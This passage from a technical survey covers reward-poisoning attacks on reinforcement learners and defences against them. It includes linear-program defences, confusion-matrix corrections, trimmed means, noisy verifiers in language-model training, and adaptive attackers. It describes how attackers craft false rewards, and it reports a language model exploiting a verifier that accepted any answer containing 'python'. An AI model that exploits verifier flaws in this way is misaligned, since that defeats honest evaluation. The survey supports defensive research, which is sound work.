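If p₄ exceeds p₁, a large enough α₁ can make the expected reward arbitrarily low, so the defender must choose action 1 at least as often as action 4. The same reasoning applies to action 7. Within those limits, the defender should choose action 4 as often as possible, because its reward of 8 is the highest the defender sees. It therefore chooses each of the three actions a third of the time, for an expected reward of 22/3, or about 7.3. Trusting the poisoned rewards and always choosing action 4 would earn 3, while the best action earns 10.

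For tasks with more states, Banihashem and colleagues write this as a linear program, which they call P3. It chooses the shares of time ψ directly:

maximise Σ ψ(s, a) R̂(s, a) subject to ⟨ψ^{π†{s;a}} − ψ^{π†}, ψ⟩ ≥ 0 for every tie,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ψ must be achievable under the task's transitions. The defence policy π_D takes action a in state s with probability ψ(s, a) / Σ ψ(s, a′). On a chain with a hundred states, solving the defender's problem took 1.8 seconds, against 0.13 for the attacker's.

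The guarantee follows from the constraints. By Lemma 1, the true score of any policy π is

ρ(π) = ρ̂(π) + Σ α_{s,a} Γ_{s,a}(π), where Γ_{s,a}(π) = ⟨ψ^{π†{s;a}} − ψ^{π†}, ψ^π⟩.

P3 makes every Γ_{s,a}(π_D) at least zero, and no α is negative, so ρ(π_D) ≥ ρ̂(π_D). The defender's score under the poisoned rewards is therefore a lower bound on its score under the true ones. No policy can guarantee a true score above its poisoned score, since the poisoned rewards may be the true ones.

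### Results on a four-state chain

Both versions of the paper illustrate the defence on a chain of states s₀ to s₃ adapted from Rakhsha and colleagues. The agent can go left or right, moves as intended 90% of the time, and otherwise lands in one of the other states at random. The true rewards are −2.5 in s₀, 0.5 in s₁ and s₂, and −0.5 in s₃, whichever action the agent takes. Under the best policy, the agent goes back and forth between s₁ and s₂. The attacker wants the agent to go right everywhere, which leaves it in s₃ most of the time.

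To achieve this with a margin of 0.1, the attacker changes four of the eight rewards. Going right in s₃ now appears to earn 0.19 instead of −0.5, and going left in s₂ appears to earn 0.07 instead of 0.5. The apparent reward for going right drops to 0.13 in s₁ and rises to 0.61 in s₂. All four changes fit Lemma 1 with an α of about 1.2 and a single tie, which is going left in s₂. The defence policy goes left in s₂ with probability 0.94 and otherwise goes right.

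| Score under | Best policy | Target policy | Defence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| true rewards | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
| poisoned rewards | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The caption beside this table in Banihashem and colleagues' journal version swaps the target policy's scores, giving −0.42 under the poisoned rewards and 0.11 under the true ones. The table is right, because the target policy must have the highest score under the poisoned rewards, and −0.42 would be the lowest of the three. It also matches the transitions, under which an agent that always goes right spends about 82% of its time in s₃, where the true reward is −0.5 a step.

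The defence recovers 0.45 of the 0.76 that the agent would otherwise have lost to the attack. The defence's two scores are equal because the constraint for the single tie binds, so Γ is zero.

### When the defence does worse than the target policy

A floor on the defence policy's own score doesn't ensure that it beats the target policy. The true difference between them is

ρ(π_D) − ρ(π†) = [ρ̂(π_D) − ρ̂(π†)] + Σ α_{s,a} [Γ_{s,a}(π_D) − Γ_{s,a}(π†)].

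The first bracket is never positive, because the target policy is best under the poisoned rewards. If Γ_{s,a}(π_D) ≥ Γ_{s,a}(π†) for every tie, the sum is not negative, and the defender can fall behind the target policy by at most the gap between them under the poisoned rewards. In the seven-action task that gap is 2/3, and the defender falls that far behind only if action 4 really earns 8. If the condition fails for even one tie, the loss has no limit, because α for that tie can be arbitrarily large in the true rewards.

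The condition always holds when actions do not affect which state comes next. It also holds on the chain, where Γ is zero for the defence and negative for the target. Banihashem and colleagues give a general test, which guarantees the condition if changing one action never shifts the share of time spent in any state by more than the square of the smallest share that any policy gives any state. This test is so strict that the chain fails it despite meeting the condition. It allows a shift of about 0.1 percentage points there, but switching from right to left in s₂ cuts the time spent in s₃ from about 82% to 25%. A defender will usually have to compute the Γs and check the condition directly.

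### Guessing the margin

The defender doesn't need to know ε exactly, because if an attack took place, the smallest gap between the target and its neighbours equals ε. But unpoisoned rewards have a smallest gap too, so the defender must decide how large a gap it would still blame on an attacker. If it sets this limit at 2 in the seven-action task, an attacker can choose a margin of 3 and make the three rewards about 6.3, 9.3 and 6.3, provided that the other four are below 6. The defender then concludes that the rewards weren't poisoned and picks action 4. The larger margin increases the size of the attacker's change to the rewards only from 6.2 to 7.8. A higher limit would have caught this attack, but the defender would also treat more unpoisoned reward functions as poisoned.

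Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, let the defender learn its limit over T rounds while the attacker adjusts the margin. After each round, the defender is told the true score of the policy it used. Its total loss compared with the best fixed setting grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so its average loss per round approaches zero as T grows. They prove that defences that ignore the attack's structure can have losses that grow in proportion to T. However, the defender needs the true scores, which are a form of clean data.

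Small errors in the rewards also matter, because they break ties. If the defender sees 7.03, 8 and 6.97, only action 1 has the smallest gap. The defender then splits its choices equally between actions 1 and 4 and expects about 7.5, but it earns 6.5, so the guarantee fails. Banihashem and colleagues found that random noise hurt the defence more when it was added after the attack than before it. Treating gaps within 0.1 of each other as ties helped, but it risks finding false ties when there is no noise.

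### Attackers with a different rule

The defence infers the true rewards by assuming that the attacker wants to change them little. If the attacker doesn't, the poisoned rewards may be compatible with any true rewards, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that no policy then has a worst-case guarantee. In the journal version, they analyse what the defender can achieve under several measures of how much the attacker changes the rewards, including p-norms. A p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the sizes of the changes, each raised to the power p. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2, and the maximum norm counts only the largest change.

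| What the defender knows about the cost | Guaranteed floor? | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | never | not applicable |
| it is some p-norm, with p finite but unknown | yes | NP-hard |
| it is the maximum norm | not for all poisoned rewards | NP-hard |
| it is Euclidean distance | yes | linear program |
| it is the sum of absolute changes | yes | convex program |

The maximum norm causes trouble because it lets the attacker change many rewards at once. Turning rewards of 10 and 3 into 6 and 7 requires a largest change of 4, and the attacker can then move every other reward by up to 4 without increasing that maximum, as long as the target keeps its margin. When p is unknown but finite, a cruder defence is still easy to compute. Any policy that never takes the target's action in any state has a true reward at least as high as its apparent reward, so the defender can pick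 the policy of this kind with the highest apparent reward. In the seven-action task, the defender would choose action 1 or 7, which both appear to give 7 but truly give 10 and 9.

Knowing the attacker's minimal-cost rule does not always help the defender. Suppose again that the attacker never alters the rewards of the target action, here action 4. The defender sees a reward of 3 for action 4 and 2 for the best alternatives. It can deduce that the alternatives' true rewards are at least 2, but in the worst case they are exactly 2, so a defender that maximises its worst-case score picks action 4, as the attacker wants. This attack also has the lowest cost against an agent that is still learning.

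Other attackers have no target policy for the defender to infer. For instance, the attackers that Sasnauskas and colleagues train their transformers against only try to lower the agent's reward.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without any assumption about the attacker's goal. They assume instead that the attacker can alter, add or delete at most r records in a fixed training set. Their agent trains with differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise so that no small group of records can change the result much. If total rewards lie between 0 and b, the expected reward J after poisoning satisfies

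J(poisoned) ≥ e^{−λ} (J(clean) − bδ),

where λ and δ describe how far r changed records can shift the probabilities of the trained policies. When δ is negligible, a λ of 0.69 guarantees half of the clean performance. In their experiments, the agent was certain to keep at least half with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for an earlier method.

This defence is not designed to recover the true rewards, and it gives little protection against an attacker who makes small changes everywhere. The attack on the four-state chain alters half of the rewards. If a training set contained every state-action pair equally often, half of its records would contain false rewards.

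Sometimes the task protects the agent. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker can set each reward separately, but an agent in a large task often estimates rewards from a few shared features, so changing one estimate changes others. Suppose a machine has settings 1, 2 and 3, and the agent assumes that reward rises or falls in a straight line with the setting. No false rewards can make it believe that setting 2 is strictly the best. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a test for whether an attack can work when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. A convex program searches for false rewards that leave the target policy's own rewards unchanged but still make that policy the best by a positive margin. If such rewards exist, the attacker can succeed with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Otherwise,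 an attack with so little tampering fails even against a standard learner with no defence.

In experiments on three simulated control tasks, using features learned by a neural network, attacks drove the agent to the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the cases that the test marked as vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 93% of those it marked as robust. The learned features varied from run to run, so the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The theorem gives no guarantee about the original task when the features only approximate it.

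## Random noise that a defender can still correct

An attacker who expects a defender to work out any fixed rule could corrupt rewards at random instead. A defender that knows the odds can still correct the rewards on average, without finding out which ones were false. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) shows how to do this when rewards take a limited number of values R₁, …, R_M. The attacker makes a fresh draw at every step, with odds that depend only on the true reward. The paper records these odds in a confusion matrix C, where C(j, k) is the probability that the agent sees R_k when the true reward is R_j.

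Suppose the true rewards are 0 and 1, and the attacker reports a 0 as a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 1 as a 0 with probability 0.2. If an action truly earns 1 in a fraction m of cases, its average observed reward is

0.1(1 − m) + 0.8m = 0.1 + 0.7m.

The defender looks for two replacement values, x₁ to record when it sees a 1 and x₀ when it sees a 0, that average to the truth in both cases:

0.9x₀ + 0.1x₁ = 0, when the true reward is 0;
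0.2x₀ + 0.8x₁ = 1, when the true reward is 1.

The solution is x₁ = 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.286 and x₀ = −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.143. Each corrected reward is the observed reward minus 0.1, divided by 0.7. With more reward levels, the equations become Cx = R, so the corrected rewards are x = C⁻¹R. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the true values if it uses the corrected rewards.

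The uncorrected rewards are good enough in a task that never ends, because this noise only rescales and shifts their averages. But if the task can end, the extra 0.1 per step can change which choice looks best. Suppose an agent can finish a job for a reward of 1 or put it off for a reward of 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. With the noise, finishing at once appears to earn 0.8, while putting it off forever appears to earn 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so an agent that learns from the uncorrected rewards never finishes.

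With three reward levels, the noise can make the worse action look better even in a single choice. If the attacker reports a true 2 as a 0 with probability 0.6 and leaves 0s and 1s alone, an action that earns 2 appears to earn 0.8 on average, less than an action that earns 1. The defender can correct this by counting every reported 2 as a 5, which brings the average back to 0.4 × 5 = 2.

### The price of the correction

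Corrected rewards are right on average but vary more than the true ones. In the binary example, a true reward of 1 produces corrected rewards with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8)/0.7 ≈ 0.57. The defender must average about 130 readings to bring the standard error down to 0.05, whereas one clean reading of a constant reward would be exact.

Correcting the noise requires more samples, and how many more depends on the determinant of C, which for binary rewards is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, here 0.7. Wang and colleagues show that the number of samples the agent needs grows by a factor of at most order 1/det(C)². If both error rates are 0.45, the determinant is 0.1, the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, and reaching the same precision takes 9,900 readings.

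The correction fails if the two rates sum to 1. With rates of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the agent sees a 1 three times in ten whatever the true reward is. The two equations then have the same left-hand side and no solution, and the mutual information between the observed and true rewards is zero. When the sum exceeds 1, the reports are informative again. Rates of 0.9 and 0.8 are no worse than 0.1 and 0.2 for a defender that knows them, because it can reverse every report. An attacker therefore destroys the most information when the rates sum to exactly 1, not when it lies as often as possible.

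Short of that point, every report still gives some information about the true reward. If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, one report carries 0.40 bits when the two rewards are flipped with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, but only 0.007 bits when both probabilities are 0.45. Even at 0.45, a defender can collect 1,001 independently flipped reports of the same constant reward and take the majority, which will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Under held randomness, the attacker instead makes one random choice, with a 45% chance of inverting every report, so all 1,001 reports agree and there is a 45% chance that they are all wrong.

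Averaging also requires repeated readings of something that doesn't change. A reward function usually stays fixed, but a moving robot's position changes between readings, so an agent that must act on a single noisy reading of its position can't average out the error.

### Estimating the error rates

A defender rarely knows the confusion matrix in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate it by majority vote. For each state and action, the agent takes the reward it has seen most often as the true one, then counts how often the reports differ from it. It pools these counts into an estimate of the matrix and updates the estimate as more reports arrive.

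A majority vote over the observed rewards works only if each state and action has a constant true reward. Otherwise, the defender can't distinguish an action that truly earns 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest from one that always earns 1 but whose reward the attacker changes to 0 in 20% of cases. The true reward must also be the one observed most often. Suppose the attacker changes a true 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 and a true 1 to 0 with probability 0.6. The determinant of the confusion matrix is then 0.3, so a defender that knows these rates can correct the rewards, but a majority vote mistakes every true 1 for a 0.

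In CartPole, where the agent can balance the pole for at most 200 steps, Wang and colleagues sometimes replaced the usual reward of 1 per step with a false reward of −1. At the highest noise level in their results table, a deep Q-learning agent averaged 17 without correction, 186 with the true matrix and 189 with an estimated one. Results on Atari games were more mixed. At a medium noise level, correction with the estimated matrix raised the score on Carnival from 920 to 4,094 but lowered it on Seaquest from 409 to 262.

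### The Distributional Reward Critic

Majority voting becomes impractical when an agent rarely sees the same state twice. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) replaces it with a neural network, the reward critic, which can learn from similar states. The framework also allows continuous rewards. Its noise model divides the range of rewards into equal intervals, and a confusion matrix gives the probability that a reward moves from one interval to another. A reward that moves keeps the same relative position within its new interval.

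Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and are divided into five intervals of length 2. A true reward of 3.4 is in the second interval, and if the noise moves it to the fourth, the agent sees 7.4. The critic uses the state, the action and the next state to predict how likely each interval is, and the method treats the most likely one as the true one. If that is the second interval, the agent shifts 7.4 back by two intervals and recovers 3.4 exactly. With four intervals of length 2.5, it would shift 7.4 back by one interval and get 4.9.

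The agent therefore needs the right number of intervals. The general version of the method, GDRC, trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and looks for the point where more intervals no longer increase their prediction loss. It takes the range of rewards from recent experience.

The critic's training loss penalises a prediction more the further it is from the observed interval. Without this distance penalty, the critic tended to classify rare rewards as common ones, and so missed the high rewards that a poor policy occasionally finds. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the penalty raised the average score from 852 to 2,127.

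Chen and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated robots, using three different numbers of reward intervals and four noise levels, for a total of 48 settings. The noise moved between 10% and 70% of rewards to other intervals. The critic that was given the intervals and GDRC, which was not, each had a score within 5% of the best in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues' correction did worse than uncorrected learning on two of the robots, even when it was given the true matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it uses only the observed reward, not the state or action.

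The method assumes that the noise depends only on the true reward and, in effect, that the interval containing the true reward is still the one observed most often. An attacker can violate the second condition without destroying the information needed to correct the noise. When a true 2 appears as a 0 in 60% of cases, as in the example above, the critic predicts a reward of 0, but a defender that knows the matrix can still recover the right average.

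### Rare corruption of any size

A confusion matrix limits which rewards the attacker can show the agent and with what probabilities. The Huber model, from robust statistics, limits only how often the attacker can act. With probability 1 − ε the agent sees a genuine reward, and with probability ε it sees any value the attacker chooses, however large.

Plain averaging fails badly against this kind of corruption. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, construct a task in which action L earns d, action R earns −d, and both have the same prospects afterwards. Suppose d is 1 and the attacker corrupts 1% of steps, reporting −299 for L and 299 for R. The average reward is then 0.99 − 2.99 = −2 for L and 2 for R. More data only makes an ordinary learner more confident that R is better.

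Their defence uses a trimmed mean. The agent splits its M readings of a reward into two halves and uses the first half to set a low and a high cut-off, each a fraction

ζ = 8ε + 24 log(4/δ)/M

from its end of the ordered readings, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. It then averages the second half, replacing any reading beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself. With 10,000 readings and δ = 0.01, ζ is about 9%. Only about 1% of the readings for L are −299, so both cut-offs are almost certain to be 1, and so is the trimmed mean. As a precaution against the rare cases in which trimming fails, the algorithm also rejects estimates outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate.

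After T iterations, the error in the agent's action values is on the order of 1/√T + √ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee holds even if the attacker sees all the agent's data and chooses which iterations to corrupt, as long as it never exceeds its share. The guarantee also assumes the agent gets a fresh sample of every action in every state at each iteration. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, remove that assumption for the Huber model, so the agent can learn from one continuous run. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error on the order of √ε.

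A simple example shows where this floor comes from. Suppose an action appears to earn 10 once in a hundred times and 0 otherwise. Those may be its true rewards, which average 0.1, or the true reward may always be 0 and the attacker may have inserted the 10s. Both explanations fit any amount of data equally well, but their averages differ by 0.1, the square root of 1%. So fresh noise does not always average out, and the defender also has to know enough about the noise or the true rewards to tell such explanations apart.

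An agent can limit the damage from false rewards if it knows the range of the true ones. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent clips its readings to that range, false values in 1% of the readings can shift their average by at most about 0.01. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses known limits as cut-offs in this way to reduce the effect of ε.

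Other papers measure corruption by the number of corrupted episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task, and allow the attacker to change transitions as well as rewards. The algorithm in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) has total regret at most on the order of C√T + C² over T episodes, C of them corrupted. With 100 corrupted episodes in a million, and ignoring constants, the first term is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T alone. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound in which corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Under either bound, regret per episode shrinks towards zero as T grows if C stays fixed, but neither bound guarantees this if the attacker corrupts a constant share of episodes.

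### Noisy verifiers for language models

The same corrections have become useful for training language models, where the errors are usually accidental. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers questions and a verifier, such as a set of software tests, scores each answer 1 or 0. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because it expects 1/3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Cai, Wang and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems. The survey reports higher error rates for a language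 model used as the verifier, which rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Many of these systems use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model produces a group of answers to each question and those with above-average rewards become more likely. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which removes the constant 0.1 in the binary example and leaves the factor of 0.7. Gupta and Joshi point out that this factor, which statisticians call Youden's index J, is the determinant of the confusion matrix.

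Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the probability p of a wrong answer changes during training:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If J is positive, the model improves; if J is zero, it drifts; and if J is negative, it gets worse. In experiments on Python programming, the change from learning to unlearning came at J = 0, as predicted.

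Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the speed of learning but not its outcome, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. But their equation implies a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, the error rate p eventually falls as 1/t², but with any false negatives it falls only as 1/t. Cutting a small error rate tenfold then takes ten times as many steps, rather than about three times as many.

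Noise can also lower the accuracy at which training settles. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Noise-corrected GRPO* for training that includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as training often does. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small models trained on school mathematics with injected noise remained less accurate than those trained without it, even when more computation was spent on generating many more answers per question.

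El Mansouri and colleagues apply the same correction as Wang and colleagues, but change how GRPO normalises rewards. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which cancels any rescaling, so recording 1.286 and −0.143 instead of 1 and 0 would have no effect. They therefore either omit the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. The table gives their results without the division, as percentages of school mathematics problems solved. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B solved 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B solved 65.7%.

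| False positive and false negative rates | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Subtracting the group average already removes the constant, so the correction in this version only multiplies the reward signal by 1/J, which is 1.43 in the first row and 10 in the last. This gives rewards more weight relative to the penalty but adds no information. The extra weight may also explain why the corrected Llama model twice beat its clean-reward score. El Mansouri and colleagues attribute those two results to a regularising effect of the correction.

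Another experiment used real reward models instead of injected noise, with their error rates estimated on a labelled fifth of the data. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, and correcting for this raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. For programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were at most 1.5 points.

Cai and colleagues do not need a labelled sample. One of their two methods requires only the false negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers the rules rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on the format of the answer, this method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

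### Verifier errors that repeat

A verifier that makes the same mistake every time is harder to learn from than one that errs at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals. Flipping 20% or 50% of the rewards for right answers, or for wrong ones, mostly delayed learning. They then made the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. Averaging reinforces this error because every answer containing the word earns the same false reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

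Errors that persist for a single question can still average out over many questions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the verifier inverted the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise, presumably because what it learned from the other 60% carried over. When the verifier inverted the rewards for 50% of questions, the model learned nothing. Holding a random choice fixed therefore does not by itself protect an attack from a defender who can average over many independent choices.

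This averaging fails when the errors share a pattern. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Zhu and colleagues, who replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Cai and colleagues' method failed to correct the resulting errors even when given the true error rates, because the errors no longer depended only on whether an answer was right.

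## Training against a fixed attacker, and attackers that adapt in return

A defender can also learn to act well under an attack without working out the attacker's rule. In the two-room example, an agent that trains and acts with the labels swapped finds the best policy by trial and error alone. Adversarial training uses this effect by simulating an attacker during training, so that the agent practises under attack before it meets a real one.

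False rewards make this harder, because an agent that learns from them alone gets no sign that its choices are bad. But in a simulation, the developer knows the true rewards and can grade the agent's choices by them, while the agent sees only the false ones.

### A transformer that practises on false rewards

Sasnauskas and colleagues train transformers in this way. They start from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a model that reads a record of past actions and rewards in an unfamiliar task and predicts the best action. During pretraining, an oracle that knows each task supplies the correct actions.

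Adversarial training adds further rounds in which the model and 200 attackers, one for each task, learn together. In each round, the model acts in all the tasks while the attackers falsify some of the rewards it sees. Each attacker then adjusts its false rewards to reduce the true reward the model earns, and the model adjusts its parameters to predict the oracle's action from the falsified record.

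The main test is a bandit with five arms. Each attacker chooses an offset φ(i) for every arm i, and looks for the offsets that minimise

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₀₀] + 10 × max(0, ‖φ‖ − 3),

where r₁ to r₅₀₀ are the true rewards and ‖φ‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of offsets. The second term is a penalty for exceeding the attack budget of 3. The model minimises −log π(a* | D), where D is the falsified record and a* is the arm that is truly best. This loss is small when the model gives the best arm a high probability.

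The best arm and the offsets differ from task to task, so the model can't succeed by memorising how to undo one set of offsets. It has to learn a general procedure for judging arms from partly false rewards.

Each arm's average reward lies between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker adds its offsets on a random 40% of the 500 steps. Regret here is the undiscounted total over all 500 steps. An agent choosing at random would have a regret of about 167, because the best of five arms averages 0.83 and a typical arm 0.5.

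The table gives the regret after 20 rounds of training. The trained transformer faces attackers that learned against a separately trained copy of it. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm that chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far. crUCB uses trimmed means.

| Agent | Attacker aimed at it | Random offsets | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
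| Transformer without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

A small example suggests how an agent can learn to ignore the false rewards from such an attack. Suppose one arm truly averages 0.9 and another 0.5, and the attacker subtracts 2 from the better arm's reward on 40% of steps. The better arm then appears to average 0.1, so Thompson sampling chooses the other arm more often. But the better arm's rewards fall into two groups, one around 0.9 and the other around −1.1. An agent that has seen many such tasks can learn that no arm truly averages −1.1, and ignore the lower group. Trimming works less well here. If crUCB discards the highest and lowest 40% of rewards, it removes the false ones but also the highest genuine ones, which leaves its estimate about 0.33 too low.

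The trained transformer does worse under random offsets than under attackers that are trying to harm it, while the other three agents do better. This is probably because a harmful attack depends on which arm is really best. The attacker has to lower the best arm or raise the others, so an agent that has met many such attackers can treat a suspiciously lowered arm as a sign that the arm is good, a clue that random offsets don't provide. In a second test, with ten arms whose rewards depend on two shared features, the trained transformer's regret was 2.5 under attack and 3.9 without an attack, although the margins of error overlap. LinUCB, a standard algorithm for such tasks, had a regret of 35 under the attacker aimed at it.

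Adversarial training reduces performance when nobody attacks. Thompson sampling does better than the adversarially trained transformer by 4.3 in a task without an attacker and worse by about 70 in a task with one, so the transformer does better on average if attackers interfere with more than about 6% of tasks. The reduction was larger on a five-by-five grid with one goal worth 1 and another worth 2. There, adversarial training lowered the transformer's total reward from 307 to 267 without an attack, but raised it from 144 to 242 when each version faced an attacker aimed at it.

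The trained agent can also handle somewhat stronger attacks than those it trained against. After training against attackers with a budget of 1, it had a regret of 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3. The training depends more heavily on the oracle, which has to know the best action in every training task. Replacing a random 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best arm raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2.

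### When the true averages stop being identifiable

Training of this kind cannot recover information that the attack has destroyed. Sasnauskas and colleagues therefore assume in their theoretical argument that the true average rewards remain identifiable, meaning that different true averages still produce different observed rewards.

Suppose the attacker can alter rewards on half of the steps. On those steps, it subtracts 0.4 from the arm that averages 0.9 and adds 0.4 to the arm that averages 0.5. Rewards from either arm then centre on 0.9 half the time and on 0.5 the other half, so the agent cannot tell the arms apart. If the attacker can alter only 40% of steps, the same changes leave the better arm ahead, with an apparent average of 0.74 compared with 0.66.

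An attacker that can report any value needs to control fewer steps than one restricted to fixed offsets. With a standard deviation of 0.3, genuine rewards from these two arms overlap a good deal, so the more flexible attacker could make the arms look identical by controlling only about a third of the steps. A limit of 40% therefore doesn't guarantee that the averages remain identifiable, and the result for fixed offsets can't simply be extended to more flexible attackers.

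### Attackers that respond during a task

The attackers above keep the same offsets throughout a task. Sasnauskas and colleagues also train adaptive attackers, each a transformer that reads the agent's past actions and the true rewards before choosing a false reward. Such an attacker could, for example, leave an arm's rewards unchanged until the agent relies on that arm.

The table compares agents that practised on fixed offsets with agents that practised on adaptive attackers, after up to 400 rounds of training.

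| Share of steps altered | Practised on fixed offsets, faces fixed offsets | Practised on fixed offsets, faces an adaptive attacker | Practised on adaptive attackers, faces an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1 | 44.6 | 21.5 |
| 20% | 17.5 | 54.7 | 26.6 |
| 40% | 22.8 | 88.1 | 37.1 |

At 40%, the agent that practised on fixed offsets has almost lost its advantage over Thompson sampling, with regret of 88.1 compared with 90.2 under the same adaptive attacker. Practising on adaptive attackers reduces regret to 37.1, a difference well outside the margins of error of 20.0 and 6.6.

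The agent trained on adaptive attackers does worse when there is no attack or when the attacker uses fixed offsets. Without an attack, its regret is 21.3 (with a margin of error of 9), compared with 13.8 for the agent trained on fixed offsets. Against fixed offsets, its regret is 38.0, compared with 22.8. That is two-thirds more regret, though Sasnauskas and colleagues call the difference quite small. They suggest mixing both kinds of attacker in training, which they have not yet tried.

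### Why adaptation lets an attacker work faster

Adaptation also helps an attacker who wants to teach a particular policy to an agent that is still learning. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five states and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to move left into the wall at the left-hand end, and to go right everywhere else. The agent uses Q-learning. On 90% of steps it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and on the rest it picks left or right at random.

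The attacker can't teach the agent what to do at the left-hand end until the agent goes there. Under a fixed rule that favours the target policy, the agent soon learns to go right in the other states. After that, it moves left only when a random choice sends it that way, with probability p = 0.05. Number the states from the right, starting with 0 for the one next to the goal, and let h_k be the expected number of steps the agent takes to get from state k to state k + 1 for the first time. If the agent starts again in state 0 whenever it reaches the goal, then

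h₀ = 1/p and h_k = 1/p + ((1 − p)/p) h_{k−1}.

This gives 20 steps for the first move left, 400 for the second and 7,620 for the third, or 8,040 in total. A fourth move would bring the total to about 153,000. Each extra state multiplies the waiting time by about 19, so it grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

An adaptive attacker, which sees the agent's current estimates, can lead the agent to the left-hand end by first making moves to the left look rewarding. Once the agent arrives, the attacker teaches it to walk into the wall, then makes moves to the right look rewarding in the other states. A fixed rule can't do this because it gives the same move the same false reward every time. When there are several target states, Zhang and colleagues' attack starts with the most distant one, then chooses routes that preserve what the agent has already learned.

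The researchers counted the steps on which the agent's policy differed from the target during runs of 100,000 steps. These averaged 9,430 under a fixed rule and 30 under the adaptive attack. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve on their own design, and the best adaptive attack they found this way lowered the count to 13. The fixed rule could change each reward by at most 0.2 and the adaptive attacks by up to 1, but a larger limit did little to help even the best fixed rules. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no faster than fixed ones.

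Zhang and colleagues prove that their fixed rule succeeds within an exponential number of steps, but they don't prove that every fixed rule needs that many. Their evidence that fixed rules need exponential time comes from experiments on chains of 3 to 12 states, where the time taken by the best fixed rule they could find grew roughly exponentially. Their guarantee that adaptive attacks succeed in polynomial time requires that the attacker can make large changes to rewards and has few target states, on the order of the logarithm of the total number of states.

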